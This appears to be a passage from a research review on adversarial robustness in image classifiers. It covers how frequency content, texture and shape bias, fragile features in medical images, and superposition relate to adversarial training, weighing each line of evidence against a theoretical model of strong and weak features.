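The idea that attacks exploit high frequencies comes largely from work on CIFAR-10. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from their barely visible high frequencies alone. The same network misclassified the low-frequency versions, which looked almost normal to a person.

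Yin and colleagues found that high frequencies also predict the label on ImageNet. Networks trained and tested on high-frequency images reached more than 50% accuracy, although the remaining patterns were nearly invisible. But they argue that adversarial examples are not purely high-frequency, because standard networks were sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies and attacks on them were spread across the whole spectrum.

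Features that withstand small pixel changes can still be fragile under other changes. Adversarial training made networks less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the very lowest ones. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, accuracy was 90.0% after standard training and 72.6% after adversarial training. Part of this difference comes from the drop in accuracy on clean images, from 96.3% to 87.3%.

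*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) restricted attacks to chosen frequencies using the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better against standard networks, and low-frequency attacks worked better against adversarially trained ones. One would expect this shift if adversarial training made networks rely on broad patterns instead of fine ones.

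TinyImageNet and ImageNet showed no such shift. Standard networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum without changing the overall pattern. Low frequencies carried much of the information about the label. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

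On ImageNet, networks are fragile at the same frequencies they most need for classification, so a split by frequency can't separate robust features from non-robust ones. The result fits feature averaging at least as well, since a network could keep using the same patterns and only detect them differently after adversarial training.

Later work supports the dependence on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that the frequencies of a perturbation depend on both the dataset and the network's own bias, and that networks trained on CIFAR-10 are sensitive to low frequencies as well as high ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet relies less on high frequencies than one trained on CIFAR-10, and is especially sensitive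 to middle frequencies.

Results for models that combine images and text are mixed. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, depend on middle and high frequencies, and that low-frequency attacks are inefficient. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), both low-frequency and high-frequency attacks on vision-language models usually succeeded at radius 8/255. These findings may be compatible, since an inefficient attack can still succeed at a large enough radius.

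### Standard training learns broad patterns first

The order of learning on CIFAR-10 appears to reverse the one in Li and Li's model. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary images and tested it throughout training on low-frequency versions of those images. After the first epoch, it classified about 40% of them correctly, even when the images kept only the components within a distance of 4. The network gradually learned to use high frequencies. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorize, it barely learned these low-frequency patterns.

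They suggest that networks learn low frequencies first because these generalize better and so reduce the loss fastest. As evidence, they trained networks on filtered images and tested them on the originals. With a cut-off distance of 12, accuracy was 75.2% after training on low frequencies and 10.0%, the same as guessing, after training on high frequencies. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the network trained on high frequencies was tested on images with strong low frequencies that were absent from its training data. High frequencies were useful in Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, which filtered the test images too.

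*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports a related pattern in a ResNet-18, whose early layers represented clean and corrupted images most similarly early in standard training and less similarly later. The corruptions were not adversarial, so this is only indirect evidence. Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel results also suggest that networks learn robust features first.

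Low-frequency patterns aren't necessarily robust, so none of these results directly measures whether networks learn robust or non-robust features first. Together, though, the results count against the idea that a network learns the fragile pattern first and then has no reason to learn the robust one. They better fit the older explanation that a network adds fragile patterns because they raise its clean accuracy.

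### Texture and shape

Texture is closer to Li and Li's own description of the weak feature. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, whereas people rely more on shape. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and recorded which class the network predicted. They measured shape bias as the number of predictions that matched the shape, divided by the number that matched either the shape or the texture.

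Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether adversarial training reduces this preference. They changed the texture of test images while keeping the overall shape, and tested each network only on images it had classified correctly before the change. The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. The "underfit" network had standard training that was stopped at a lower clean accuracy.

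| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy after texture change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 0% | 16.8% |
| Standard, underfit | 69.0% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Adversarial, radius 1/255 | 79.1% | 1.7% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial, radius 4/255 | 72.2% | 20.1% | 21.1% |
| Adversarial, radius 8/255 | 66.4% | 31.2% | 19.8% |

All the adversarially trained networks were more accurate than the standard ones after the texture change. But the most accurate of them had almost no robustness, and accuracy fell slightly as robustness increased. So less reliance on texture can't explain most of the robustness. Zhang and Zhu also found that adversarially trained networks responded mainly to the outlines of objects, while the maps for standard networks looked noisier.

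Newer studies question the original texture test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the test put texture in the background as well as on the object, which favored texture answers. They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed the texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% after the same shuffle. The smoothing left about half of the measured texture, so the network may rely on texture more than the 80% suggests.

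The shuffle is meant to remove local shape, such as the form of an ear. If standard networks depend on local shape this heavily, they use visible object parts and not just texture, though they may detect those parts in a fragile way.

The result also shows a limit of the patch model. Li and Li's network adds up its responses to the patches, so shuffling whole patches would not change its output. Each shuffled piece in Burgert and colleagues' test was about 37 pixels wide, which suggests that real networks use patterns much larger than a small filter.

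Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, built a cleaner test, with separate shape and texture images that people could recognize. On the older test, 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks preferred shape significantly more than the baseline did (p = 0.00005). On the new test, the difference was not significant (p = 0.489), and adversarial training didn't make the networks better at using either cue. The nonsignificant result doesn't rule out an effect, but the apparent shift from texture to shape depends heavily on the test.

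*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) finds that hidden neurons in robust networks mostly detect low-level features, with no strong bias towards shape or texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) finds that color distortion, noise and blur during training substantially reduce texture bias, while random cropping increases it.

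A texture isn't necessarily fragile. A zebra's stripes are a texture, but a change of 8/255 per pixel can't erase them. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for aerial and satellite images relied most on texture, which often defines classes such as fields or residential areas, while networks for medical images depended more on color. Neither finding shows that those cues are non-robust.

### Non-robust features in biomedical images

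Perturbation learning selects features by how fragile they are, regardless of their appearance. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, applied this method to five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes tissue slides, CT scans and ultrasound. They used wide residual networks, random target classes and a perturbation radius of 4/255.

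The networks trained only on attacked images scored well above chance on the original test images in all five datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, their balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, it was 81.6%.

With random targets, some of this accuracy could come from robust features that leak through the attack, as Goh showed for CIFAR-10. The two-class result is stronger evidence if the target always differed from the true class, as the description implies. Every training image would then look like the class opposite its label, so leaked robust features couldn't explain the result.

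Mouton and colleagues also used TRADES to train networks adversarially, and tested them on images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and changes in contrast. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two datasets with the largest improvements on corrupted images.

| Dataset | Standard, clean | Adversarial, clean | Standard, corrupted | Adversarial, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
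| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy under AutoAttack across the five datasets, while the other networks fell almost to zero. Adversarial training also gave the best results on corrupted images for every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST.

These results support the claim that many kinds of image contain fragile patterns that predict the label. They fit less well with the part of Li and Li's model in which either feature alone gives almost perfect clean accuracy. On PathMNIST, the network that relied mainly on robust features was 12.5 points less accurate on clean images. The fragile patterns may contain extra information, as in the older explanation, but adversarial training may also make the robust patterns harder to learn. The experiments used images of only 32 × 32 pixels and didn't measure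 the features' strength, density or order of learning.

### Networks that represent fewer features

If adversarial training discards weak features, the trained network should represent fewer features overall. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* tests this on a small network that compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W represents one input feature, and a feature counts as dropped if its column is shorter than 0.01. In the main experiment, 30 features were robust, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 were non-robust, with values multiplied by 0.2. Each feature was active in 10% to 22% of inputs. Half of the adversarial training loss came from clean inputs and half from inputs perturbed by a one-step ℓ2 attack.

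At all four activity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 non-robust features and no others. The standard network dropped none at the two lowest levels, so standard training could represent both kinds of feature.

The chosen feature strengths account for much of this result. The attack radius was a tenth of the average input length, which is about 1 when each feature is active in 12% of inputs. That is about five times the largest possible value of a weak feature, while a strong feature had a value of at least 5.3 when active. Because the loss is the squared reconstruction error, a strong feature also counts about 900 times as much in the loss as a weak one. The experiment confirms that adversarial training can discard features much weaker than the attack, but it uses no real images and no classification task.

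### Which parts of the match hold

The best-supported assumption is that some predictive features are fragile. CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet and the biomedical datasets all contain patterns that predict the label on new images but that a small attack can change. The evidence doesn't show that these patterns are textures, or that each one is weak in the original image.

The assumed differences in strength and density between robust and non-robust features fit CIFAR-10 only loosely. Its high-frequency patterns are weak and numerous, standard networks are fragile to changes in them, and adversarial training shifts the networks' sensitivity towards lower frequencies. But no one has measured whether the sums in the density condition favor these high-frequency patterns, and the calculation with 1,024 patches suggests they may not. On ImageNet, fragile and useful frequencies overlap too much for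 this description to fit.

The claimed order of learning has the least support. On CIFAR-10, standard training learns broad patterns before fine ones. One could test the claim directly by adding two artificial features to real photographs, one strong in a few patches and one weak in many, and measuring how quickly a network learns each. Varying the number of patches containing the weak feature would show whether the order reverses where the theory predicts. This would avoid the circularity in Li and Li's experiment, because the features would be known before training. It would not show how strong or dense the photographs' natural features are.
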